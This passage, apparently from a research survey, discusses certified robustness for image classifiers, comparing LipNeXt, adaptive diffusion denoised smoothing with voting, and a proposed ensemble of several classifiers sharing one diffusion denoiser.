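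None of these recent systems combines separately trained classifiers by voting or averaging. LipNeXt, the Lipschitz network with more than a billion parameters, does not either, and it needs only one evaluation per certificate.

Horváth and colleagues tried a related idea, combining four older denoisers in front of one classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) repeats a random multi-step denoising process and combines the results by vote. On ImageNet, using five votes instead of one increased the share of images with a correct certified label but lowered accuracy without certification. All the votes come from the same denoiser and classifier, so voting reduces the effect of randomness in the denoising but can't correct an error that the classifier makes every time.

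A more direct test would put several different classifiers behind one diffusion model. The model would clean each noisy copy once for all of them, so on ImageNet a second classifier would increase the parameter count by about 36% instead of doubling it. The certificate would still hold without a new proof. The gain might be small, because every classifier would receive the same badly cleaned images and might make the same mistakes on them. There seems to be no published result for such an ensemble.
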